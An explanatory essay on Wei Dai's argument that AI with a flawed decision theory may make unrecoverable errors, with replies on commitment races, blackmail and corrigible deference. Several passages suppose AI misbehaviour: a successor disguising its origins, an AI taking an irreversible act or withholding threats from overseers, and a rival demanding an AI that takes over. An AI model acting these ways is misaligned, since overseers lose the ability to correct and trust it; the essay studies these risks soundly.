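# Can decision theory be left to AI? Wei Dai's case about unrecoverable errors, and the replies

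## What would it mean to leave decision theory to AI?

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what an agent believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, but it can be a firm or a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* treats the subject as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as of choices, because much of it concerns how these attitudes should fit together. A rational choice can still turn out badly. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls a decision right if no alternative would have turned out better, and rational if the agent had most reason to make it at the time. By these definitions, someone who declines a lottery ticket that goes on to win has made a rational decision but not the right one.

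The main decision theories agree about nearly all everyday choices but disagree when other agents can copy or predict the chooser. That rarely happens to people, but it could happen to AI systems all the time, since anyone who holds a program can run it twice or simulate it in advance. Partly for this reason, some early AI safety researchers came to think that people had to settle decision theory before building machines smarter than themselves. Others think it can wait, because capable and well-motivated AIs will work it out. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did early work on cryptocurrency and later proposed one of the theories in dispute, has argued about this for years and does not fit neatly into either camp.

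### A dilemma against a copy

Suppose someone scans an agent, builds an exact duplicate and puts the two in identical rooms. They play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each must either cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own winnings. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the copy's mirror them.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $3 | $0 |
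| **Agent defects** | $5 | $1 |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing the agent does in its own room affects the other room, so it treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* dollars on average, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* dollars. Defecting is worth 1 + *p* dollars more, whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The copy reasons identically and defects too, and each gets $1.

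Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. News that the agent has cooperated is also news that its copy has, which means $3, while news that it has defected means $1, so it cooperates. The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *q*, the expected payoff in dollars is 3*q* for cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) for defecting, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

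The third approach, logical decision theory (LDT), is a family of views that includes the updateless decision theory (UDT) Dai proposed in 2009. An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The same procedure runs in both rooms, so the agent is choosing between $3 each and $1 each, and it cooperates.

EDT and LDT agree here for different reasons, and those reasons lead them to different choices in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, which some defenders of EDT dispute, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. CDT and LDT agents who like smoking go ahead, since abstaining wouldn't change their genes.

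A defender of CDT can point out that the defector in the copy case made no mistake about causes. Whatever the copy did, the defector got a dollar or two more than it would have by cooperating. Critics object that agents who reason this way predictably leave with $1 while the others leave with $3. More computing power would not obviously settle this decades-old dispute, because the two sides already agree on every number in the table.

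### Why not let the AI repair itself?

If the CDT agent has a day's warning before the scan, it behaves differently. Rewriting itself today would cause tomorrow's copy to cooperate, so the rewrite is worth making by the agent's own standard. An agent with a flawed decision theory can therefore see a reason to change it.

Eli Tyre asked about this possibility in a LessWrong discussion of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute's early researchers imagined a "seed AI" that would improve itself repeatedly until it was superintelligent. They expected many of its first components, perhaps all of them, to be faulty, and the AI would examine its own workings and replace the bad ones. Tyre asked why decision theory was not "just one more thing that the AI would iron out", since if researchers could notice that a theory left an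 agent open to exploitation, the AI could too.

Tyre was responding to Dai's account of the original worry. As Dai remembered it, the worry was that people had to solve decision theory fully beforehand, because an AI without the right theory might give in to a threat from a distant agent it had only reasoned about, lose a commitment race (a contest in which each bargainer gains by binding itself first), or be unable to cooperate with other AIs.

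One reply to Tyre is that an agent needs a standard to recognise a flaw, and its standard is the theory it already has. A robot with a miscalibrated camera can learn from bumping into things, but a CDT agent judges every proposed change to itself by what the change would cause. If it considers rewriting itself on Monday, it has good reason to become an agent that cooperates with copies made from then on. But if someone scanned it on Sunday, nothing it does on Monday has any causal effect on that copy, so by CDT it should keep defecting against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, uses the name Son-of-CDT for the agent that CDT agents would build, and holds that it never turns into LDT. If he is right, self-improvement repairs only part of the flaw.

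MIRI's researchers have also given a reason to study decision theory that does not depend on anyone installing a theory in a machine. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that designing an aligned smarter-than-human system, one that pursues what its makers intend, has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for designing a misaligned one. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, call one version of this the "deconfusion" case. Its proponents compare aligning an AI without understanding agency to building a Moon rocket without calculus. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has similarly said that decision theory puzzles matter because they reveal holes in the current understanding of good reasoning, and that the aim was never to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Dai remembers a rather different history, though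 both accounts may be accurate for different people or different years. Tyre's question has much less force against Bensinger's version than against Dai's, because an AI that later repairs its own theory does not help the people who had to design it while confused.

### Who does the philosophy?

People might finish decision theory themselves and build the result into their AIs. They might instead build AIs first and have them work on the problem later, under human oversight. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano have argued for this approach to philosophical questions generally. Or people might learn enough about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right, to build AIs that do philosophy reliably.

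In a 2012 comment, Yudkowsky was sceptical of any proposal to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its designers could not solve. He thought this was possible in principle but "definitely very unreliable". A faster machine helps with a calculation that is hard because it takes too many steps. Philosophical problems, on his account, are hard because "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer". Anyone who had the procedure could probably get the answer with relatively little computing power. He asked readers to imagine someone claiming to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand CPU-years.

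The objection is strong against a programmer who must write down in advance what counts as solving the problem. It is weaker against a machine that learns to do philosophy however people do it, because people have made some philosophical progress without such a procedure. Dai grants in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that humans acquired philosophical ability for reasons nobody understands, so nobody can rule out that AIs will acquire it too. He thinks it "pretty risky" to rely on this. Yudkowsky's question also applies here in another form, because if nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning good, it is hard to check whether an AI's philosophy is helping.

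### What Dai actually holds

Readers could easily take Dai for someone who wants people to solve decision theory before AI arrives. He does not think they can, at least not definitively enough to rely on. In 2019 he set out what he took decision theory research to be for. He thought it useful for:

1. learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, and so helping with metaphilosophy and with questions about what grounds moral and other norms;
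2. understanding how AI might go wrong through flawed decision procedures;
3. making progress on related puzzles such as free will, counterfactuals and coordination;
4. firming up the foundations of human rationality.

And he said that for him it was not meant to:

5. supply a correct decision theory to serve as the specification, or the training target, for a potentially superintelligent AI;
6. help build safety arguments showing that some AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws.

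Rice and Manheim cite the item about flawed procedures as an example of a modest case for such research, one that does not claim the research matters more than other safety work. Dai confirmed this reading when a commenter pressed him on why he had picked decision theory over other subjects. He said he had not made that comparison and was explaining why he stayed interested despite his pessimism about a definitive solution.

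His reason for the last two items is that any theory people devise might contain a flaw that other agents can exploit, or might lead an agent that uses it to bargain and cooperate badly. Nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and a proposed definition could itself be flawed. Researchers can only keep searching for flaws, and finding none does not prove there are none. In an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, Dai said he worried less that the institute would fail to solve its philosophical problems than that it would solve them incorrectly and believe it had succeeded. Elsewhere he gave two precedents, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity). Both looked very good for a time and then turned out to be incomplete.

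Dai argues that if people build superintelligent AI at all, they will need it to do philosophy, because otherwise philosophical progress will fall disastrously behind every other kind. He has even suggested that it would be a mistake to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy, at least until the philosophy itself recommends something else. But he considers it dangerous to give AI this work without understanding metaphilosophy. Replying to Tyre, he agreed that a seed AI would ideally solve decision theory for itself "by doing good philosophy", but he saw a serious risk that it would do bad philosophy and get the answer wrong.

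A commenter objected that this doesn't make the problem any easier, because a method guaranteed to find the right decision theory is trivially a solution to decision theory. Dai agreed that this follows logically but denied that finding such a method is as hard as solving decision theory directly. For example, someone who has to factor a very large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to start dividing.

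He also guessed that small mistakes in metaphilosophy might be easier to recover from because correct metaphilosophy may have a larger "basin of attraction", meaning that reasoners who start out somewhat wrong still correct themselves towards it. He noted that people do not seem to act on anything close to a correct decision theory, but they may well reason about philosophy in a way that improves with use. His own precedents lend this guess some support, since people used philosophical reasoning to discover that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction were incomplete.

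Dai was still discussing the problem in June 2026, in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview for the research group Forethought's podcast. One topic was whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

### Five ways it could go well

Dai's 2019 argument is about philosophy in general. Decision theory is one of his examples of a philosophical problem specific to AI, or at least to MIRI's approach to it. He argues that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many questions that people find very hard. He first listed three ways AI might still go well, then added two that others suggested, which made him slightly more optimistic. The five are described below as they apply to decision theory.

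| Route | What has to happen | Who settles decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Philosophy first | People answer all the important questions and program the answers in | People |
| 2. Metaphilosophy first | People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in | AIs |
| 3. Learning from people | AIs learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated ones | AIs |
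| 4. Long reflection | Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI but before space colonisation, for thousands or millions of years | People, perhaps with AI help |
| 5. Corrigible AI | AIs accept correction from their users and protect those who care about philosophy until they have answers | Users and their AIs |

If deferral means leaving a question for future AIs to answer, alone or with people, only "philosophy first" rules it out entirely. "Metaphilosophy first" defers decision theory but not the question of how to reason about it, and Dai's own position points to this combination. Learning from people defers both, and Dai earlier called it a "black-box" approach because the designers use human philosophers' minds without understanding what those minds are doing. A long reflection counts as deferral only if AIs take part. Corrigible AI is what most of Dai's critics mean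 by deferral, and Shah said he was most optimistic about this route.

Dai concludes that all five look hard to reach without something going wrong on the way, because developers compete, coordination is difficult and human values can easily go astray. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the routes he and others could think of, but that repeated failure to find an easy one is still some evidence that the problem is hard. Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a "pretty good future" might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but did not want to rely on it.

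The corrigible route requires that ignorance not cause a disaster in the meantime, a condition that matters especially for decision theory. The commenter who had pressed Dai about metaphilosophy imagined an AI called ALICE, which other agents can exploit when it is built but which will fix the flaw within a hundred years. If somebody exploits ALICE before then, it may later understand exactly what it did wrong and still be unable to get back what it lost.

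## How could a wrong decision theory cause a loss that cannot be undone?

Another agent can take something from an AI like ALICE only if it has a way to exploit the flaw in ALICE's decision theory. Yudkowsky described one such way in a 2018 Facebook discussion. Michael Cohen had put the chance that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would bring an "existential win" (roughly, a secure long-term future for humanity) above 99%. He shared MIRI's view on almost everything else and asked why anyone expected such an agent to fail. Yudkowsky answered with an example about how the agent would divide $10.

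### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way. If it refuses, both get nothing. They play only once. A CDT responder accepts any offer above zero, because once the offer has been made, refusing it only loses the money.

An LDT responder considers that the proposer may have predicted its answers before choosing an offer, in which case its policy affects the offer it gets. If the responder predictably refuses anything under $9.99, a CDT proposer that has simulated it will offer $9.99, because that leaves the proposer a cent and any lower offer leaves it nothing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the same analysis in whole dollars, with the responder getting $9.

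A responder can also protect itself without demanding nearly everything. Suppose it thinks $5 each is fair. If it accepted every low offer, proposers who predicted this would always make low offers. If it refused them all, two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would never reach a deal. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair offer just rarely enough that it doesn't pay. If the proposer would keep $8, any acceptance probability below 5/8 leaves it expecting less than $5. For an offer of *q* dollars below $5, his example of a rule is to accept with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01, which gives these results:

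| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

People reject low offers more often than this. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers but only 27% of $2 offers, so proposers who tried to keep $8 of the $10 averaged $2.16, while those who offered an even split averaged $4.80.

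A proposer can use the same trick by agreeing to a demand for $9.99 with a probability just under one half, so that the demand earns less than $5 on average. The CDT proposer can be exploited because it always gives in. But Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived the probabilistic rule from a formal decision theory, and that when two LDT agents meet, neither has an obvious way to commit "logically first".

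### Why the successor might give in too

Cohen asked what would happen if the CDT agent could rewrite itself freely and no other advanced AI existed yet. Surely it could follow this reasoning and make itself unexploitable before any adversary arrived? Yudkowsky said no. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The CDT agent considers building a successor that never gives away more than $5.
2. It predicts that an LDT agent will ignore this stubbornness, having already simulated the CDT agent's reasoning and worked out how to exploit it.
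3. It sees no way to change the LDT agent's policy, because the policy depends on a prediction of its reasoning and not on the physical effects of what it builds.
4. Against a fixed demand for $9.99, a stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent. It builds the compliant one.

The LDT agent's prediction then comes true, and its demand succeeds. In Yudkowsky's words, "CDT agents lose all the precommitment wars", and so do the agents they build.

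In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had already described a related case with larger sums, in reply to people who would leave decision theory to the system itself. In their "Retro Blackmail" problem, a researcher has obtained a wealthy AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only after concluding from the code that the AI would pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays.

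The researcher's prediction amounts to running a copy of the AI. A CDT agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and sees the following losses:

| | Copy would rewrite itself | Copy would not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI rewrites itself** | No virus, no loss | Virus released, AI refuses: $150 million |
| **AI stays as it is** | No virus, no loss | Virus released, AI pays: $100 million |

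On this view, rewriting never helps and could cost an extra $50 million, so the AI stays as it is. The researcher foresees this, and the AI loses $100 million. If the AI were certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch. An LDT agent notices that it and the copy will do the same thing, so it is choosing between losing nothing and losing $100 million. It rewrites itself, and the researcher never releases the virus.

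The argument depends on which version of the code the researcher reads. If the researcher were about to steal the AI's current code, CDT would recommend rewriting it, because that would change what the researcher found. But the researcher gets the original code, which no rewrite can change, so Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would turn down the patch even before the researcher got hold of that code. The argument also assumes that the AI judges every change to itself by CDT. Dai distinguishes reasoning with one's current decision theory from reasoning philosophically about it, and a CDT agent that could reason philosophically about CDT might conclude that it is mistaken, as some people have.

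### Is the exploiter realistic?

Cohen doubted that "son" of a CDT agent has a definite meaning. If it means any agent created after a CDT agent has existed, it covers every future agent, since at least one human has already followed CDT. He asked whether an LDT AI would get only a cent because its programmer had a CDT ancestor. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen countered that what a CDT agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. If LDT agents would treat some available design fairly, he argued, the CDT agent will choose that design.

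Neither Yudkowsky nor Cohen wrote down a model of the game that would settle their disagreement. Retro Blackmail supports Yudkowsky, but only when the attacker has the original code and acts on a prediction made from it. If a rival meets the finished successor and knows nothing about its maker, the choice of design can causally affect how the rival behaves, and Cohen's objection is much stronger.

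Linda Linsefors made the related point in the same discussion that an LDT agent has to know where the successor came from before it can exploit its origin. The successor could hide its history, pretend that it had always been LDT-like, or leave others unsure. The disguise need not be perfect, because a rival that cannot tell agents apart has to treat them alike. Suppose a share *r* of the agents the rival might meet have CDT origins and would give in, while the rest refuse any demand above $5. Demanding $9.99 then earns 9.99*r* dollars on average, while demanding $5 earns $5, so the larger demand pays only if *r* is above about one half. But secrecy won't help once someone has the original code, and an AI's developers may have left plenty of other evidence of its origin.

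Cohen also objected that if the first advanced AI is powerful enough to stop anyone from building a rival, it will never meet an exploiter. He argued that an AI secures an existential win only if it can prevent rivals, so once people know how to build one that can, a better decision theory adds nothing. He admitted that resting his case on this would be "a good deal of capitulation". He would be conceding that CDT agents are exploitable and denying only that anyone will be around to exploit them. The objection fails if several developers reach similar capabilities at about the same time. It also does not cover threats from distant agents that the AI only reasons about, which were part of the original worry as Dai remembers it.

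The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT differently in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of a theory from the LDT family. He argues that whether its followers do better than CDT agents depends on their environment, how one measures success and what the agents care about. Once a threat has arrived, the CDT agent that pays does better than the agent that refuses. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to submission will also refuse, which deters blackmailers. In the ultimatum game, a CDT proposer that minds humiliation more than it values a cent would turn down the $9.99 demand. So the weakness comes from combining CDT with purely selfish or financial goals. But somebody would have to build in the pride from the start, because, by the reasoning in Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent without it would not add it later to deter someone who works from its original code.

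### Simulating a rival for too long

Replying to Tyre, Dai wrote that the serious risk was an AI going wrong in subtle ways, "not so much that it would pick CDT or Son-of-CDT." His example was an AI that weakens its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long.

Suppose agents A and B must divide $10, and A simulates B to find out what B will accept. If A runs the simulation until it learns B's final demand and then takes the best deal left, B has a reason to commit to taking $9. A will see the commitment and settle for $1. If A had stopped earlier and decided independently, B would have gained nothing by committing. A can later realise its mistake and delete the simulation, but B will still be committed to taking $9.

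The mistake is easy to make because free information does no harm, on average, to an agent dealing only with nature. It can do harm when someone else chooses what the agent will find. An obvious precaution is to commit before simulating the other agent. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025 ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), relied on this precaution. Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and withdrew the claim that resisting such influence is easy, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from turning into a disaster.

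### Commitment races

If agents gain by committing before they learn about each other's commitments, each has a reason to hurry. An agent is early if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed sooner by the clock. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this race could go wrong for agents that consider only their actions' expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents make threats when they expect others to give in, and give in themselves when a threat is credible.

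The incentives can be seen in a small game where A and B each demand a share of $10. If the demands total $10 or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each can either commit to demanding $8 now or wait to see what the other does and then respond. If both wait, they settle on $5 each.

| | B waits | B commits to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | $5 each | A gets $2, B gets $8 |
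| **A commits to $8** | A gets $8, B gets $2 | Both get nothing |

An agent that commits early while the other waits gains $3 at the other's expense, but two incompatible commitments destroy the whole $10. If A thinks that B will wait with probability *s*, committing is worth 8*s* dollars to A, and waiting is worth 5*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 + 3*s*. Committing is better when *s* is above 40%. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to wait or commit, committing is reasonable for both given their beliefs, and neither gets anything.

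Greed isn't necessary either. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently, and go to war when they meet years later. One AI objects to anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. These can differ when the sides' situations differ. Suppose A has no use for more than $6 of the $10, while B could use all of it. The Nash solution gives each $5, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A $3.75 and B $6.25. If A has bound itself to insist on its Nash share and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands total $11.25 and both get nothing.

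Yudkowsky thinks this happens only to agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed opponent. If someone demands $6 of the $10, he offers it with slightly less than 5/6 probability, and committing earlier doesn't help them. But DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this rule deters only agents that choose their demands in response to it. An agent that has already committed to $8, hoping most others will give in, will not revise its demand. Against that agent, the probabilistic rule earns $1.24 on average, while giving in earns $2. Both sides can have the same reason not to let their demand depend on the other's policy. The rule would still work if nearly all capable agents adopted it, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect they will, although he thinks smart agents will probably avoid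 catastrophic conflict overall.

Dai is also less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says others got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural issue he does not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

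None of this makes a disastrous race the likely outcome, and Kokotajlo does not say it is. One commenter noted that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, throwing away the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. But refusing to swerve while blindfolded is also a commitment, and if both drivers do this, they will crash.

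### Which losses would last?

An unrecoverable error is a mistake whose harm remains even after the agent has found and fixed the flaw that caused it. A binding commitment becomes an unrecoverable error if the AI makes it before noticing the flaw, cannot release itself afterwards, and then meets an agent whose demands conflict with it. People can usually go back on an oath, but a program might bind itself by altering its own code or by giving control of its resources to a simpler program that it cannot overrule. The AI could allow exceptions for mistakes it hasn't thought of, but working out the right exceptions takes time, and meanwhile it may learn of a rival's commitment.

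Even a sensible commitment can end badly. In a 1984 example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, two people share an island. One has a bomb and cannot help carrying out threats, and uses this to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the master forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both.

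An AI can also lose resources to a rival without binding itself to anything. The loss is permanent only if the rival exists while the AI still has the flaw, knows enough about the AI to exploit it, and can't later be made to return what it took. Cohen's all-powerful first AI would have no such rival, and Linsefors's secretive successor would keep a rival from learning enough to exploit it. The size of the loss also matters. An AI that loses $4.99 in one game can bargain better in the next, but it may never catch up if it loses most of what it has in the first. In Dai's extreme case, the exploiter demands that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it.

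An AI with a flawed decision theory may create a flawed successor that is never corrected. This can happen only if the AI can replace or rewrite itself, it judges the replacement by the same flawed theory, and nobody with a different standard can step in later. Good goals would not be enough to prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein stress that a system can have the right preferences and still go wrong in how it works out what would happen if it acted differently. Yudkowsky allowed that developers could "plausibly get away with" a CDT agent for a first, limited task. The agent would have to think only about things close to it in space, time and probability, and it could not be superintelligent across all domains or free to modify itself.

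## Would a cautious AI that defers to people avoid such errors?

In 2018, Shah argued for starting with limited systems in a reply to Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory*. He agreed with Bensinger about why the puzzles matter but wasn't planning to work on them. He expected the first powerful AI systems to be "not that much more powerful than humans", and thought researchers could make them safe by working directly on machine-learning techniques. Those systems could then help with the theory, including decision theory, before anyone scaled up. He found it plausible that aligning AI *much* more powerful than people would require the understanding MIRI was after, but also plausible that it wouldn't.

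He also doubted that the theory would apply to the first powerful systems. Updateless decision theory, he said, does little to explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A commenter objected that older theories, including CDT and game theory, strongly influenced how people built such programs. Shah allowed that a new theory might have the same influence one day, but he would be surprised if powerful AI came soon. And if nobody can build powerful AI without the theory, putting the theory off does little harm. He worried about the case where people can build it without the theory and the result is a catastrophe.

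Eight years later, much of this forecast looks accurate. The most capable systems came out of deep learning, with little help from MIRI's kind of theory, and they now do some of the research on making AI safe. The part about scaling up looks less accurate, because developers have kept building stronger models without waiting for anyone, human or machine, to settle decision theory. A slightly superhuman AI may have very little time to work calmly on the problem.

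### Trying and succeeding

Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is intent alignment, and it doesn't require the AI to succeed. An AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. An AI that tries to build an aligned successor but builds an unaligned one is also aligned.

By this definition, an AI with a bad decision theory can be perfectly aligned. If it gives away $9.99 of its operator's $10 because it concludes that it can't get more than a cent, it is still trying to get the operator as much as it can.

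Shah described Christiano's approach as first building an AI that is trying to help (motivation), and then making it good at helping (competence). The more common approach is to define the behaviour people want and optimise for it, which can go badly if the definition is wrong. Shah thought motivation was the urgent half, because an AI that means well will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. Dai thought some of the problems this split classed as competence were just as urgent. Christiano agreed that a definition of alignment shouldn't settle priorities, and said it wasn't obvious that alignment should come first.

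Shah left the rest until later because, he argued, a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and take no irreversible, high-impact action until they do. He was talking about human values, but applied to decision theory, the claim would be that an AI can start without the right theory if it has enough sense not to bind itself to anything before it and its overseers have thought the matter through.

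Dai asked Christiano when people would have to answer hard philosophical questions if AI development went as Christiano hoped. Christiano replied that they would have to when a question bore directly on a decision and an error would be really bad, as with a gamble that had a small chance of a very large payoff. His best guess was that humanity would get many centuries' worth of thinking done first, though he called the timescale "a pretty wild guess". He could see no serious candidate for an earlier critical choice. Dai suggested that bad philosophy had already contributed to the build-up of nuclear weapons, but Christiano thought better philosophy would have reduced that danger only very slightly. A commitment race is a stronger candidate for an early critical choice, because how to act in one is a question of decision theory.

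Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubted that good motives would prevent catastrophic mistakes. In her example, a user's well-meaning AI, Alpha, comes to believe that it is inside a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, Beta. The user in that simulation would approve some irreversible act, so Alpha carries it out, but Alpha is actually in the real world. The example resembles the old worry about threats from distant agents. Shah accepted that such flawed reasoning could be disastrous but saw no argument that it was likely. He suggested that the first such AIs might never think about simulations.

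He used an analogy to defend working on motivation first. Suppose someone has to say whether 21 coin flips came up mostly heads. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip 1% of the time. Another is perfect but has only an even chance of being ready. The first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Relying on the perfect one gives the right answer 75% of the time, because the person has to guess if it isn't ready. The analogy works well for errors that are small and rarely matter on their own. But an AI that bargains over everything it controls may lose most of it through a single error.

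### Which acts can't be undone?

Dai asked how an AI could tell that an action was high-impact before it had a utility function, a numerical ranking of how good outcomes are. Judging whether an action is reversible raises the same problem, because no action can be undone in every detail, so reversing it means restoring what matters. A new tree can replace a felled one for someone who wants shade, but not for someone who loved that particular tree. Dai thought Shah's rule would work only if the AI was already fairly sure what people valued.

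Alex Turner, who was developing a way to measure impact, disagreed. His method penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. These goals can be simple or even random, because a drastic act tends to change how well the AI could achieve almost any goal. He reported that the method had produced the behaviour he wanted in unpublished experiments. He still expected some complex values to suffer, but only through something mild or "as a continuation of the status quo".

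Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #23*, asked for an impact measure that would rule out every extinction scenario and still permit most of what people already use AI for. He doubted that this was possible without any knowledge of values, goals or the environment. He pointed out that building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games.

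His answer to Dai relied more on going slowly. The AI would begin with a limited set of tasks, so people wouldn't have to judge every possible action, and the set would grow as they worked out what they wanted. Risk-averse overseers would deliberate for a long time before approving anything that looked especially consequential.

A cautious AI that defers to people would probably avoid some decision-theory errors but not others. A binding commitment removes options on purpose, so the AI should notice that it needs permission. But simulating a rival happens inside the AI's own computer and looks like ordinary research, even though in Dai's example it lets the rival take $9 of the $10. The AI would think to ask first only if it already knew about this danger.

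### Would anyone insist on caution?

In his 2019 exchange with Shah, Dai pointed out that AI companies compete for users. If an AI has to do what its user demands, it will be only as cautious as the user. If companies agreed to keep risky technologies away from users, those technologies could still leak or be reinvented. And if AIs answered to overseers instead of users, that much power could corrupt them. Shah agreed that the corrupting effect was a problem, but he still hoped that most of the power would lie with overseers and that governance would stop users from seriously harming everyone else.

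Dai had a similar worry about AIs that depend on human approval. He thought they would be at a disadvantage against fully autonomous ones in at least one crucial area, such as speed, warfare or coordination. Christiano thought the disadvantage could be very small. An AI might learn in advance what its overseers would approve, and even if it still had to consult them, the overhead might be under 1%. That seems reasonable for routine work, but it's less reassuring if a rival makes an ultimatum unlike anything in the AI's training, because the AI would then have the most need to consult its overseers.

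Shah also hoped people would agree to hold off on dangerous steps, such as colonising space, until they understood more. Dai asked why people couldn't then agree to hold off on AI itself until they had solved the motivation problem. Shah thought it was easier to restrain something that hadn't started, while AI development was already under way. Dai wondered whether the same argument would have sounded as good when AI was new.

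Even careful overseers might not stay reliable. In a fast-moving world, a deferential AI would ask them many questions, and some could damage the judgement it depends on. Dai compared a person to a badly designed AI with "spaghetti code" and many security holes that has passed its tests only under a narrow range of conditions. An AI sincerely trying to help might give such a person a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

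Shah replied that many of these dangers exist without AI. A question that would corrupt people if an AI asked it would presumably also corrupt them if they thought of it themselves. He suggested that people could work with the AI on a theory of which questions are dangerous, and that the AI could hold back the doubtful ones until the theory was finished. Dai saw no good way to do this without solving hard philosophical problems. But Shah was also pessimistic about leaving people out. Philosophers have worked on human values for thousands of years, and he doubted that an AI could do better and get it right on its first try without human feedback.

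Threats make it even harder to choose between asking and staying silent. A threat works only if the target learns of it, so an AI that reports every threat to its overseers helps the blackmailer. If it withholds the threat, as Shah suggested doing with doubtful questions, it has to decide by itself how to respond.

### Waiting while a rival commits

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah defends society's decision to keep using unfair AI systems while people fix them, arguing that the benefits outweigh the harm. This makes sense when fixing the flaw stops most of the harm, but repairing ALICE doesn't recover its losses.

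The arguments about caution can also be applied to commitment races, though the exchanges were not about them. In the game where each side can either commit to demanding $8 of the $10 or wait, an AI that always waits for its overseers avoids the outcome where both sides commit and get nothing. But a rival that knows the AI always waits can commit without risk and take $8 instead of $5.

A long wait also gives rivals more chances to make a damaging commitment. If the chance that someone does so is 1% a year, it reaches about 87% over 200 years. AIs might fit Christiano's centuries of thinking into far less calendar time, but this helps less if the rivals think equally fast.

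Deference could also be an advantage in bargaining. A salesperson who can't lower the price without calling the manager is hard to pressure, and so is an AI with no authority to accept a demand. The rival then has to pressure the people it defers to, so this works only if they are prepared to refuse. They could give the AI an interim rule, such as Yudkowsky's probabilistic one for unfair offers, but then they would be choosing part of a decision theory early, which deferral was supposed to avoid.

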